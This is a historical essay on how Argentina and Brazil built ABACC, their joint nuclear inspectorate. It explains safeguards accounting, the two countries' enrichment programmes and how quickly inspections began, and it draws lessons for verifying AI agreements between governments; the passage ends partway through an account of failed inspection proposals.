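# ABACC: how Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other's nuclear programmes, and what it implies for verifying AI agreements

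## The two nuclear programmes and the meaning of safeguards

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC, from its initials in Spanish and Portuguese) is a nuclear inspectorate that Argentina and Brazil created through the Bilateral Agreement, a treaty they signed in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. It checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons by sending Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. A Commission of four, two from each country, governs it, and a small Secretariat in Rio de Janeiro runs it from day to day. By ABACC's own count, it had 98 inspectors and 75 facilities to cover in 2025, and carried out 119 inspections. It is still the only two-country body of its kind, as Dunlap noted in *ABACC to the future* (2022). Since 1994 it has worked alongside the International Atomic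 Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that does the same job for most of the world.

Before ABACC, nobody inspected the whole of either country's nuclear programme. In the 1980s both countries had plants that could eventually have made material for a bomb. No foreign inspector had a right to enter these plants, and this was legal.

### How safeguards work

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. One method, gaseous diffusion, pushes a uranium gas through porous membranes, which the lighter isotope crosses more easily. It is simpler than using centrifuges but takes more energy, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms*. Centrifuges spin the gas so that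 the heavier isotope drifts outward. Either method can continue past 5% toward the level needed for a bomb.

A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach the 4% used in reactor fuel, a plant has to remove 825 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 7 in 175. To go from there to the roughly 90% used in bombs, it has to remove only another 167, which leaves 7 in 8. These figures ignore the uranium-235 that any real plant loses along the way.

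Plutonium is the other route to a weapon. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. Reprocessing dissolves that fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon. The IAEA's rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), open by stating that peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material.

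So inspectors cannot settle much by asking what a plant is for. They follow the material instead. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that they use to check that nobody has diverted it to weapons, and the core of the method is bookkeeping. The operator records what comes in, what goes out and what is on hand. The national authority passes reports to the inspectors, who audit the books and then count, weigh and sample the material itself. The difference between the two is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

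MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gas, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because no measurement is perfect and some material sticks to the pipes. The inspector has to judge whether the gap is bigger than these effects can explain. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors also check that the plant is built and run as its operator declared, which is called design information verification, because an undeclared pipe could be used to remove material without it appearing in the accounts.

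The aim is to detect, in good time, the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium the IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. (ABACC had 4,780 significant quantities under its control in 2025. That is not a count of potential bombs, because the unit also has values for natural and low-enriched uranium, which would need a lot more processing first.)

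Safeguards deter a government through the risk that inspectors will catch it early, but they don't physically stop anything. Under the 1960s rules, inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff, and the IAEA may not ask a state to shut one down without an explicit decision by the IAEA's Board. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) makes plain that the agency can do nothing inside a country without that country's consent, set out in a specific agreement. What the agency can do there therefore depends on what the agreement covers.

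### Two kinds of agreement

The older kind of safeguards agreement follows IAEA document INFCIRC/66. The state promises not to use certain listed items for any military purpose. An item is listed if the IAEA helped supply it, if a supplier country and its customer both asked the IAEA to monitor it, or if the state volunteered it. Safeguards also cover plutonium from a listed reactor, and any plant for as long as it processes listed fuel. But the agreement does not require a country to admit inspectors to a plant that it built itself and supplies with uranium it mined itself.

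The newer kind of safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s, after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, an arrangement known as full-scope safeguards. It first reports all the material it has, and the IAEA uses this report to draw up a single inventory, whatever the material's origin. If inspectors learn of a secret enrichment plant in a country with full-scope safeguards, any uranium in the plant that is missing from the inventory is evidence of a breach, whereas under the older kind of agreement the same plant may not break any rule.

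The older kind of agreement is stricter in one respect, because it forbids every military use of the listed items, including submarine propulsion. A full-scope agreement bars only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, and lets a state take material out of safeguards for naval propulsion if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. No state had made such an arrangement by 1989. Brazil's navy had a strong interest in this difference between the agreements.

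Neither Argentina nor Brazil had accepted full-scope safeguards by 1990. Both had agreements of the older kind, which covered plants built with foreign help. Other governments worried most about the plants the two countries had built themselves.

### Argentina's programme

Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) dates from 1950, and its leaders wanted above all not to depend on foreign suppliers. They chose reactors that run on natural uranium and use heavy water to slow the neutrons, so they did not have to buy enriched fuel abroad. Atucha I, which used German technology, began operating in 1974. Embalse, with twice the capacity, used Canadian technology. Both had IAEA safeguards, but they are hard to inspect because operators change fuel while the reactor is running, and spent fuel containing plutonium comes out a little at a time rather than at a yearly shutdown. Dunlap lists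 both among the plants on which ABACC concentrates.

In November 1983, three weeks before the elected president Raúl Alfonsín took office, Argentina's outgoing military government announced that the country had a gaseous diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, outside safeguards. INVAP, a company that grew out of CNEA, had built it. The plant produced a few tons of slightly enriched uranium in its first year, according to *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues, 2015). The Wisconsin Project estimated that at its projected capacity the plant could supply uranium for about four weapons a year, but added that budget cuts seemed to have delayed its completion.

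The same was largely true of the pilot reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires. Argentina began building it in 1978 and halted work in March 1990 for lack of money. Its planned capacity was 15 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly two significant quantities. If Argentina had reprocessed spent fuel from Atucha I or Embalse there, safeguards would have followed the fuel into the plant, but they would not have covered unlisted fuel from a home-built reactor. *Argentina*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a small precedent, a set of hot cells (shielded rooms for handling spent fuel) that ran from 1969 to 1972 without international safeguards. Figures for how much fuel they treated vary greatly, which is unsurprising because no inspector kept a count.

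### Brazil's two programmes

Brazil instead bought a reactor that needs enriched fuel, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse. In 1975 it signed a much bigger deal with West Germany, for eight reactors over 15 years and the technology for the whole fuel cycle. For enrichment, the Germans offered the jet nozzle, an experimental process that shoots uranium gas around a tight curve. It never became competitive. Under pressure from abroad, Brazil and West Germany signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1976. The archival study *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) calls this agreement comprehensive, which can mislead, because it gave inspectors full access to everything in the joint programme but no access to anything else.

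Brazil's armed forces concluded that the German deal would not bring them nuclear independence, and from about 1978 they set up a secret parallel programme. The air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers. The army planned a natural-uranium, graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. The navy built centrifuges, first at a nuclear research institute in São Paulo and then at its Aramar centre in Iperó, about 100 kilometres away.

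Only the navy's programme got far. Freire Junior and colleagues date the start of operations at Aramar to 1982 and full disclosure to 1988, so the centrifuges ran for about six years before the public learned of them. A study from the London School of Economics (LSE) describes the navy as the one service that argued against building weapons; it wanted a nuclear submarine. The army's reactor was never built. In a 2012 article in Nuclear Engineering International, Feu Alvim, who was ABACC's first Brazilian Secretary, and Guimarães put its planned power at 0.5 megawatts. If that figure is for heat, the usual rule of about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day gives just under 200 grams a year, or more than 40 years to make 8 kilograms. The army could have learned a good deal from such a reactor, but it would not have been a practical source of plutonium for bombs.

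Sources disagree about whether either country intended to build a bomb. Carasales (1999), in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't*, insists that Argentina never had a weapons project. He was an Argentine ambassador defending his country's record, which is a reason to give his account somewhat less weight. Dunlap, in a doctoral dissertation, writes of "early-stage weapons development programs" in both countries. *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999), which summarises a workshop of former officials from both countries and the United States, reports little evidence that Argentina or Brazil made a concrete decision to build weapons, though some in Brazil's military wanted the ability to make a nuclear explosive. A secret document of Brazil's National Security Council from November 1984 listed explosives for "peaceful purposes" among the aims of the parallel programme.

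Carasales admits that Argentine officials always assumed that if Brazil made a weapon or set off a "peaceful" explosion, Argentina would have to do the same. Argentina therefore seems to have been keeping the option open, and quite likely Brazil was too. The difference between keeping the option open and building a weapon hardly matters to an inspector, who would need to see the same plants in either case.

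### Treaties and "peaceful" explosions

Both governments could have ended the suspicion by joining the NPT, but they refused for decades. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five keep their arsenals, promise to negotiate about disarmament, and open only the civilian plants they choose to inspection. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept full-scope safeguards. Argentina and Brazil called this discriminatory, and José María Ruda, an Argentine ambassador to the United Nations, described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

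The complaint was reasonable, because most countries that joined had no nuclear industry and gave up nothing, whereas Argentina and Brazil would have given up something real. But they also had practical reasons to stay out. Carasales describes how Argentina told foreign suppliers that the IAEA could inspect any technology they sold it, but that if they refused to sell, it would build its own without inspectors. This often worked, and a country with full-scope safeguards could not have tried it. Argentina also hoped to export nuclear technology and feared that inspectors would steal its industrial secrets. And as Doyle points out, the two countries' common front meant that neither had to hold out alone.

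The Treaty of Tlatelolco, a regional treaty opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and requires its members to accept IAEA safeguards. By August 1989 it was in force for 23 states, but not for Argentina or Brazil. Argentina had signed but not ratified. It wanted to settle its safeguards agreement first, and the talks stalled because the IAEA insisted on the same terms that NPT members accept. Brazil had ratified, but under Article 28 the treaty would not bind it until every eligible state had joined, unless it waived that condition. It had not done so, and the treaty therefore did not bind Brazil while Argentina stayed out.

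Both also claimed a right to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, an idea that sounded less odd then than it does now. According to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva, the Mexican delegate spoke in 1967 of one day digging canals and ports with nuclear explosives, and named Brazil and India as sharing his view. Article 18 of Tlatelolco allows such explosions, even with "devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons", as long as they respect the rest of the treaty. Argentina and Brazil took that literally. Some of the nuclear powers replied that the article permits nothing until someone invents a peaceful explosive that could not serve as a bomb, which nobody has done. Wrobel writes in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* that the right became "a question of principle" for Brazil. Carasales, who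 defends nearly everything else in Argentina's policy, admits that Argentina had no project for such an explosion, nor even a serious idea for one.

The claim still had consequences for inspectors. In February 1975, nine months after India tested what it called a peaceful device, the IAEA's Director General told the Board that the older agreements already ruled out using listed items for any nuclear explosive. A "peaceful" device could therefore come only from unlisted plants and material, and both countries were working on such plants and material by the 1980s.

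Argentina and Brazil signed the Bilateral Agreement in July 1991 and, according to Doyle, ABACC began operations a year later. There are three views on what this speed implies for verifying an AI agreement between two governments. The most hopeful is that verification can begin within months once both governments want it. Others argue that ABACC started quickly only because it followed some two decades of contacts and technical work. Sceptics hold that Argentina and Brazil were an easy case because, though rivals, they never seriously feared each other, and that countries with more to fear should not expect to move as fast.

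## The case that ABACC shows how fast verification can start

The view that verification can begin within months rests on what Argentina and Brazil did between July 1990 and January 1991. In July, the two governments asked their nuclear experts to write common safeguards rules. By January, each country had the other's lists of nuclear plants and material, and they had started inspecting each other, although they had not yet signed a treaty and ABACC did not exist. Getting that far in six months was an achievement, because both had kept foreign inspectors out of their enrichment plants for years.

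Much of the detail about those months comes from Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who helped write the rules and then worked for ABACC as a planning and evaluation officer. He described them to an audience in Israel in 1996. The transcript is *Afternoon Session*, from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington.

### Six months without a treaty

On 6 July 1990 Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil issued a communiqué in Buenos Aires reaffirming their predecessors' promises on nuclear cooperation. The request to the experts, which Marzo called "very mysterious", came the same month. They had to merge two sets of safeguards rules so that a company handling uranium would have the same duties and rights in either country, which was hard because the existing rules differed. The experts met five or six times that year, alternating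 between the two countries. They assumed that Brazil's national authority, CNEN, would inspect Argentina and that Argentina's, CNEA, would inspect Brazil. Nobody had mentioned a new agency or the IAEA to them.

In September, Collor went to Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, and threw a spadeful of lime onto what was, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals*, an intended nuclear test site. He meant it as a sign that Brazil had given up nuclear explosives.

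On 28 November 1990 Menem and Collor met at Foz do Iguaçu, Brazil, and approved the experts' rules as the Common System. *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina* (Burns, 1990), a memo to members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes an English text of their declaration. The presidents gave the countries 45 days, until 12 January 1991, to complete a first stage: swap initial inventories of nuclear material and lists of all their nuclear facilities, inspect each other's "centralized register systems", and show the IAEA how the new records and reports would work. The presidents also undertook to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

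Marzo dates the exchange of lists and inventories to January 1991, so the two countries either met the deadline or missed it by less than three weeks. This is probably the best evidence for the hopeful view, because the presidents set a date that most diplomats would have thought absurd and their officials more or less kept to it.

It is less clear what the inspectors did in those first months. The "centralized register systems" were the national accounts. Auditing them is part of safeguards, but an auditor who reads that a store holds 40 drums of uranium still has to check what is in them. Marzo describes "a kind of ad hoc inspection regime" that ran before the treaty, but he doesn't give a number of inspections, and his table of inspections starts only in 1992. By early 1991 the two countries seem to have been checking each other's accounts. It is not known how much material anyone measured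 that year, and it may not have been much. The inspections also rested only on a presidential declaration, which either side could have abandoned without breaking a treaty.

The idea of a separate agency came late. The *Verification cotton* study quotes an interview in which Marzo recalled Menem and Collor saying at Foz do Iguaçu that they wanted an organisation to run the Common System. This surprised the experts, and the declaration itself does not mention one. The officials who worked out the idea worried that if CNEN's own staff found uranium missing from an Argentine plant, Brazil would in effect be accusing Argentina. An agency that belonged to both countries could raise the matter without starting a quarrel between governments.

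Negotiators turned all this into the Bilateral Agreement in less than eight months. Menem and Collor's governments signed it on 18 July 1991, both congresses approved it, and it took effect on 12 December. The next day, in Vienna, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, under which the IAEA would apply full-scope safeguards of its own. ABACC had existed for one day when its first Secretary, Jorge Coll of Argentina, signed on its behalf.

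Progress then slowed. *Nuclear co-operation in South America*, a 1994 article in the IAEA Bulletin by Marzo, Biaggio and Raffo, describes the first months of 1992 as a search for premises, staff and money. ABACC signed a headquarters agreement with Brazil in March, the Secretariat started work in Rio de Janeiro in July, and the two countries submitted their initial inventories in September.

That last date looks odd, because the countries had swapped inventories 20 months earlier. The delay was probably partly because the experts had to do their work twice. They had modelled the Common System on INFCIRC/66, the older kind of IAEA agreement, because both countries were familiar with it. Once the IAEA was to be a party, they had to rewrite the system to fit INFCIRC/153, the full-scope kind. Marzo says this was a lot of work, mostly for plant operators, who had to change how they kept records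 and made reports. The fast start in 1990 therefore made more work for the operators later.

### Choosing where to start and stop the clock

The table gives the main dates and how many months each fell after the request to the experts and after the signing of the Bilateral Agreement. A minus sign means the event came before the signing.

| Event | Date | Months from July 1990 | Months from July 1991 |
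|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents approve the Common System | November 1990 | 4 | −8 |
| Exchange of inventories; first ad hoc inspections | January 1991 | 6 | −6 |
| Bilateral Agreement signed | July 1991 | 12 | 0 |
| Bilateral Agreement in force | December 1991 | 17 | 5 |
| Secretariat starts work | July 1992 | 24 | 12 |
| ABACC receives initial inventories | September 1992 | 26 | 14 |
| ABACC finishes checking material outside IAEA safeguards | December 1993 | 41 | 29 |
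| Quadripartite Agreement in force | March 1994 | 44 | 32 |
| IAEA starts its own initial verification | June 1994 | 47 | 35 |
| IAEA practically finishes it | March 1995 | 56 | 44 |

Verification can be said to have taken anything from six months to nearly five years to start, depending on which events are measured. Six months is the time from the request to the first look at the other side's accounts. The usual figure of one year runs from the signing of the treaty to the opening of an office. Both figures are correct, but a government worried about cheating wants to know when its inspectors had seen all the declared material that nobody had checked before. That took until December 1993, about three and a half years after the request.

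ABACC had checked only what the two governments declared. When Marzo gave his talk in 1996, the IAEA had finished measuring the initial inventories but was still visiting plants and comparing documents to see whether the governments had left anything out. It had set no date for finishing. The IAEA was cautious because, while it was doing the same exercise in South Africa, the government there announced that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

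Supporters of the hopeful view can reasonably reply that safeguards do some good long before they cover everything. ABACC went early to the plants that had worried other governments most. *Argentina-Brazil Nuclear Non-Proliferation Initiatives* (Redick 1994) singles out Argentina's gaseous diffusion plant and Brazil's centrifuge plant among the first on-site inspections. A few visits to those two plants probably reduced the risk more than dozens of visits to university laboratories would have. The record therefore supports the claim that useful checks can begin within months, but not the stronger claim that two governments can be confident about each other in that time.

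### Inspections, staff and money

Marzo's talk included yearly figures for ABACC's inspections. A "person-day" here is one inspector working for one day.

| | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design information verifications | 6 | 11 | 73 | 5 |
| Inventory and interim inspections | 5 | 24 | 113 | 139 |
| Total inspections | 11 | 35 | 186 | 144 |
| Person-days in the plants | 28 | 106 | 562 | 683 |
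| All person-days, including preparation and reports | 114 | 373 | 1,506 | 1,489 |

An agency can open within a year of a treaty and still do very little inspecting, as ABACC did. In 1992 it carried out 28 person-days of inspection, equivalent to two inspectors working for just under three weeks, across two countries with about 60 facilities between them. Even in 1993, its inspectors averaged about nine person-days a month in the plants.

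ABACC's verification work grew quickly after that. Coll told the IAEA's General Conference in September 1994 that ABACC had turned that year to the plants already under IAEA safeguards, which accounts for much of the jump in design information verification. According to the IAEA record of the meeting, the first joint inspections with the IAEA, in June, took another 289 person-days, 132 in Brazil and 157 in Argentina. Coll expected a second round in November to complete the IAEA's initial verification by the end of the year, but that verification lasted until about the following March.

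By 1994 ABACC was already doing about as much fieldwork as it would as a mature agency. In 2012, according to ABACC's own annual report, its inspectors spent 569 person-days in the plants, compared with 562 in 1994. ABACC therefore reached full size roughly two and a half years after its Secretariat opened, which is quick for an international body.

ABACC had made 46 inspections by the end of 1993 according to Marzo's table, but 56 according to the 1994 article by Marzo and colleagues. Marzo did not explain the difference in either place, and Coll and Redick give no total that would settle it. The higher figure may include some of the ad hoc inspections of 1991, or the two counts may treat a visit to several parts of one site differently, but these are guesses. The difference matters little here, since either total is less than a third of the number of inspections ABACC made in 1994 alone.

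In 1994 ABACC had a permanent staff of only 14: the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, six senior technical officers, two administrative officers and four assistants. (Redick counted about 16.) ABACC also had a list of some 60 inspectors, half from each country, which had grown to about 70 by 1996.

ABACC's budget in 1994 was about $2 million a year, excluding the inspectors' salaries, which the two governments paid, and equipment. It had planned a $1.5 million equipment programme, completed a first stage worth $150,000 and was spending $500,000 on a second. By 1996 the budget had risen to $3.5 million, still without the salaries. Marzo thought this "a lot of money for Brazil and Argentina", and some costs never appeared in ABACC's accounts. The safeguards division of Brazil's national authority grew from six people when Marzo worked there to 12 or 14 by 1996. The US Department of Energy helped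 to train inspectors and donated $400,000 for surveillance equipment. Marzo considered surveillance equipment one of ABACC's weak points, and in 1996 ABACC was still installing its first surveillance system at Brazil's enrichment plant.

### Where ABACC saved time

ABACC probably saved the most time by borrowing inspectors from the national authorities and other official bodies when it needed them, rather than hiring its own. It usually paired a safeguards specialist with someone who designed or ran the same type of plant at home. People with that experience need little training, and in 1992 ABACC held only two training seminars, one in each country.

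Borrowed inspectors go back to their regular jobs, so if a dispute comes up a year later, whoever handles it may not have been at the inspection. ABACC therefore wanted very detailed reports. This is one reason why, in 1992, it paid for about four days of an inspector's time for every day in a plant. By 1995 it paid for about two days.

It also helped that both countries already had experience with nuclear accounting. Some of their plants had been under IAEA safeguards since the 1960s and 1970s. One of the Argentine agreements, for a research reactor, dated from December 1964, according to the IAEA's *The text of the instruments connected with the Agency's assistance to Argentina* (1995). Many operators therefore knew how to keep accounts that an outsider could audit, and the national authorities knew how to collect them. Without that experience, the two countries could hardly have exchanged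 inventories 45 days after deciding to. Laboratories already existed too, including one in Rio de Janeiro that Brazil had built for safeguards work in 1983 with IAEA support. ABACC used it to analyse samples from Argentina.

ABACC kept accounts for all the material, but it sent its inspectors first to the plants that the IAEA did not cover. This explains why, according to Redick's paper, it had inspected slightly less than half of the two countries' 60 facilities by mid-September 1993, when it had less than four months left to finish its first round. It did not need to inspect them all, because its aim for the end of 1993 was for every plant to be under either its own safeguards or the IAEA's. Coll reported that it had achieved this.

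This was a sensible way to begin, but it also means that ABACC owed some of its speed to the IAEA, whose inspectors had been covering the other plants for years at no cost to the new agency. Two countries without an existing inspectorate would have had far more to do to reach the same point.

The last advantage was accidental. The Quadripartite Agreement needed the approval of both countries' congresses. Argentina moved quickly: Menem's government submitted the text in February 1992, and the upper house approved it unanimously in August. Political turmoil delayed approval in Brazil. *Nuclear-Related Trade and Cooperation Developments, February 1994-May 1994* (1994), a chronology in the Nonproliferation Review, covers the final weeks. A Brazilian Senate commission rejected the agreement on 13 January 1994. By then Germany, whose new law would stop nuclear exports to countries without full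 safeguards, was reportedly considering ending its nuclear cooperation with Brazil. The full Senate approved the agreement on 9 February, and it took effect on 4 March, almost 27 months after it was signed.

Marzo thought the delay was useful because it "gave time for ABACC to implement its activities". The dates support this view. If Brazil had been as quick as Argentina, the agreement with the IAEA could have taken effect in August 1992, when the Secretariat was a month old and did not yet have the two countries' inventories. Instead, ABACC had 20 months to build its accounts, train people and finish its first round of checks.

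This is evidence both for and against the hopeful view. ABACC began work without waiting for the IAEA, which its supporters admire. But it was not really ready when it opened, because it needed a 20-month grace period before it could work beside an experienced inspectorate.

### Euratom and the chemical weapons inspectors

Whether ABACC was fast also depends on how quickly other inspectorates started work. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the most similar, since its inspectors check civil nuclear material across several countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stores worldwide under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some of the figures below are ranges of months because the exact date of the first inspection is uncertain.

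| | ABACC | Euratom | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries at the start | 2 | 6 | 87 |
| Treaty signed | July 1991 | March 1957 | January 1993 |
| Months from signature to entry into force | 5 | 9 | 52 |
| Months from signature to first inspection | 12–17 | 37–45 | 53 |
| Months from entry into force to first inspection | 7–12 | 28–36 | 1 |
| Early scale | About 60 facilities | About 140 installations | 115 inspections in 21 countries in seven months |

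ABACC's figures leave out the ad hoc inspections of 1991. If those are counted, the first inspection took place six months before the signing, and neither of the other two bodies did anything similar.

Measured from signature, ABACC was easily the quickest to start, but the comparison with Euratom is a little unfair because Argentina and Brazil could borrow methods that others had spent three decades developing. Euratom's treaty took effect in 1958, according to NTI, an American non-profit. The IAEA was then only a few months old, and there was hardly any safeguards practice to copy. Euratom set up its corps of inspectors in May 1960, and by the end of that year they had worked in every member country with nuclear installations.

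The OPCW is larger than ABACC but carried out its early inspections faster, which is evidence against the idea that small agencies are naturally faster. Its first inspection took place on 1 June 1997, just over a month after the convention took effect, at an American plant that was destroying chemical weapons. By the end of November it had made 115 inspections and visits, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997). ABACC made 11 in the whole of 1992. The Arms Control Association, another American non-profit, reported that by mid-February 1998, less than ten months after the convention took effect, the OPCW had carried out initial inspections at every declared weapons-related site of the original members. ABACC took two years to finish its first round in two countries.

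The OPCW had more money and staff than ABACC, and its treaty set a six-month deadline for the most dangerous sites. Its members were less punctual with their declarations than Argentina and Brazil. By the end of November 1997, 31 of the 101 countries that owed the OPCW a declaration had not sent one, and inspectors cannot plan a visit to an undeclared plant.

This evidence suggests that two countries acting alone mostly save the time it takes to bring a treaty into force. Argentina and Brazil did that in five months. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not take effect until 180 days after the 65th country had ratified it, which was more than four years after it was signed. During those years, the OPCW's preparatory commission wrote procedures and trained inspectors, so the first team could leave for the United States within weeks of the convention taking effect. ABACC likewise did much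 of its preparation while Brazil's Senate was considering the agreement with the IAEA.

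## The case that two decades of preparation made the quick start possible

Marzo recalled that the experts who wrote the common safeguards rules in 1990 had already met on a training course. People who see 1991 as the end of a long process emphasise details like this. By the time Menem and Collor gave their orders, Argentine and Brazilian officials had been visiting each other's plants for 17 years. Their governments had settled their worst quarrel and had let four different schemes for checking nuclear plants come to nothing. On this view, the preparation began in the early 1970s, and two governments that want to copy ABACC should expect years of groundwork.

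### Atucha and the dam

Much of the evidence comes from Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). They brought seven retired Argentine and Brazilian officials together in Rio de Janeiro in 2012, showed them declassified documents and questioned them for three days, a method called critical oral history. The officials mattered more in some episodes than in others, and most of them were diplomats.

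In 1973 a Brazilian engineer, Julius Wilberg, visited Argentina's Atucha I reactor. In June 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, a delegation from Brazil's war college visited it too. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then a secretary at the Brazilian embassy, brought a list of questions from Brazil's nuclear technicians about how long fuel stayed in the reactor. Fuel that comes out early contains plutonium better suited to bombs. After five or six questions the plant's director, Jorge Cosentino, told him not to worry, because they were not building a bomb.

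Cosentino also told his guests that Argentina had no plans to reprocess Atucha's plutonium, and he invited Brazilian technicians to come and learn whatever they wanted. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (2022) treats this invitation as the start of lasting technical cooperation. That may overstate its importance, since Argentina began building the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza four years after the invitation. Cosentino was probably sincere, but as a plant director he could not commit his government to what he said.

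Brazil's foreign minister, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, set out the advantages of cooperating in a memorandum to President Ernesto Geisel, an army general. Geisel wrote on it that cooperation would have to wait for "the resolution of pending issues", including Itaipu, according to archival research in the *Verification cotton* study.

Itaipu was a dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned on the Paraná River, less than ten miles upstream of Argentina. Brazil expected it to supply about 30% of the country's energy. Argentina wanted to build another dam with Paraguay downstream at Corpus, and feared that Itaipu would leave it short of water. Raising the water level behind Corpus would give Argentina more power, but would also back the river up further toward Itaipu's turbines. Some Argentines worried that Brazil could flood them by opening Itaipu's gates, and spoke of a "water bomb".

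The dispute ran from the mid-1960s to October 1979, when the three countries agreed on water levels for both dams, though Argentina never built Corpus. Negotiators had most of the text ready under Geisel, but a late Brazilian plan to install 20 turbines instead of 18 upset the talks. His successor, General João Figueiredo, met his goal of settling the dispute within his first year.

Former diplomats from both sides largely blame the Itaipu dam for everything that failed before 1979. But in September 1976 Carlos Castro Madero, the naval officer who ran Argentina's CNEA, proposed a joint declaration to dispel doubts about the two programmes, and Brazil turned it down for other reasons. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation* draws on notes by the head of Brazil's nuclear power company, who wrote that Brazil was busy with its German deal and that Argentina would be a poor market for Brazilian nuclear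 exports, and did not mention Itaipu in the notes. The dam was enough to prevent an agreement, but the two countries might not have reached one even if that obstacle had been removed earlier.

The two governments moved quickly once they had settled the dam dispute. Seven months later, in May 1980, Figueiredo, who had spent part of his childhood in Argentina, became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Buenos Aires in 45 years. There the two governments signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Attempts to draft one in 1967, 1972 and 1974 had failed.

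The 1980 agreement covered trade and research, and contained nothing on non-proliferation or inspections. Roberto Ornstein, who handled CNEA's foreign relations, described four deals that went with it. Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium, which Brazil repaid with a little interest. A Brazilian company made the base of the pressure vessel for Argentina's Atucha II reactor. A sale of Argentine ore-treatment technology fell through because it did not suit Brazil's deposits, and a plan to supply fuel tubes failed because nobody had asked Furnas, the company that would have to use them. The two countries gained useful practice in working together from these deals, but learned nothing about hidden uranium.

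Brazil did Argentina a bigger favour in 1982, when Argentina fought Britain over the Malvinas, or Falkland Islands. Brazil stayed officially neutral, but it gave the Argentine navy logistical support, made it harder for British forces to refuel and represented Argentina's interests in London after diplomatic relations broke down. The Argentine and Brazilian armed forces then began to plan more for threats from outside South America. The *Verification cotton* study treats the Falklands war as the point when the prospect of war between Argentina and Brazil disappeared.

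Some in Brazil's army still saw Argentina as a threat in the mid-1980s. Sebastião do Rego Barros, a Brazilian diplomat, remembered a briefing that the army minister arranged for the foreign minister in about 1985. Officers warned that in a war with Argentina, Brazil's ammunition would last five hours and the army would retreat as far north as Curitiba. Some of this was surely a plea for money. But as Argentina soon found out, the 1982 Falklands war had not convinced the people who could block inspections in Brazil that Argentina was no longer a threat.

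### The schemes that failed

Between 1974 and 1986 there were four proposals for some kind of inspection. The table compares them with what the two countries finally did.

| Proposal | Who would inspect | Open to other countries? |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany's SUDATOM, 1974 | A regional organisation | Yes |
| Findley's plan, 1977 | Each country inspects the other | No |
| Alfonsín's bilateral system, 1985 | Each country inspects the other | No |
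| Alfonsín's regional body, 1986 | A regional organisation | Yes |
| ABACC, 1991 | A joint agency, with inspectors from both countries | No |

Werner Ungerer, a West German ambassador, proposed SUDATOM, a regional body modelled on Euratom with Brazil and Argentina as its first members, while his country was negotiating to sell Brazil reactors and enrichment technology. West Germany had a commercial motive, since regional inspections would make it easier to sell sensitive technology to a country that refused to join the NPT. The Brazilians were not convinced, and the talks moved on. SUDATOM would have tied Brazil to Argentina when Geisel was refusing to cooperate with Argentina, which probably counted against it. Brazil could also get what it wanted from the Germans without SUDATOM, and did so by accepting IAEA safeguards on the joint programme.

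In August 1977, Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, took a plan to the capitals of Argentina and Brazil. The two countries would give up nuclear explosives and let each other monitor their nuclear plants on site, without joining the NPT. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, partly because it might calm Canada, an important supplier that had tightened its terms after India's nuclear test. Brazil dismissed it as the initiative of a private citizen, and President Jimmy Carter's administration was sceptical too. According to Mallea and colleagues, American diplomats later came to support mutual inspections, and the Argentines kept raising the idea with Brazil.

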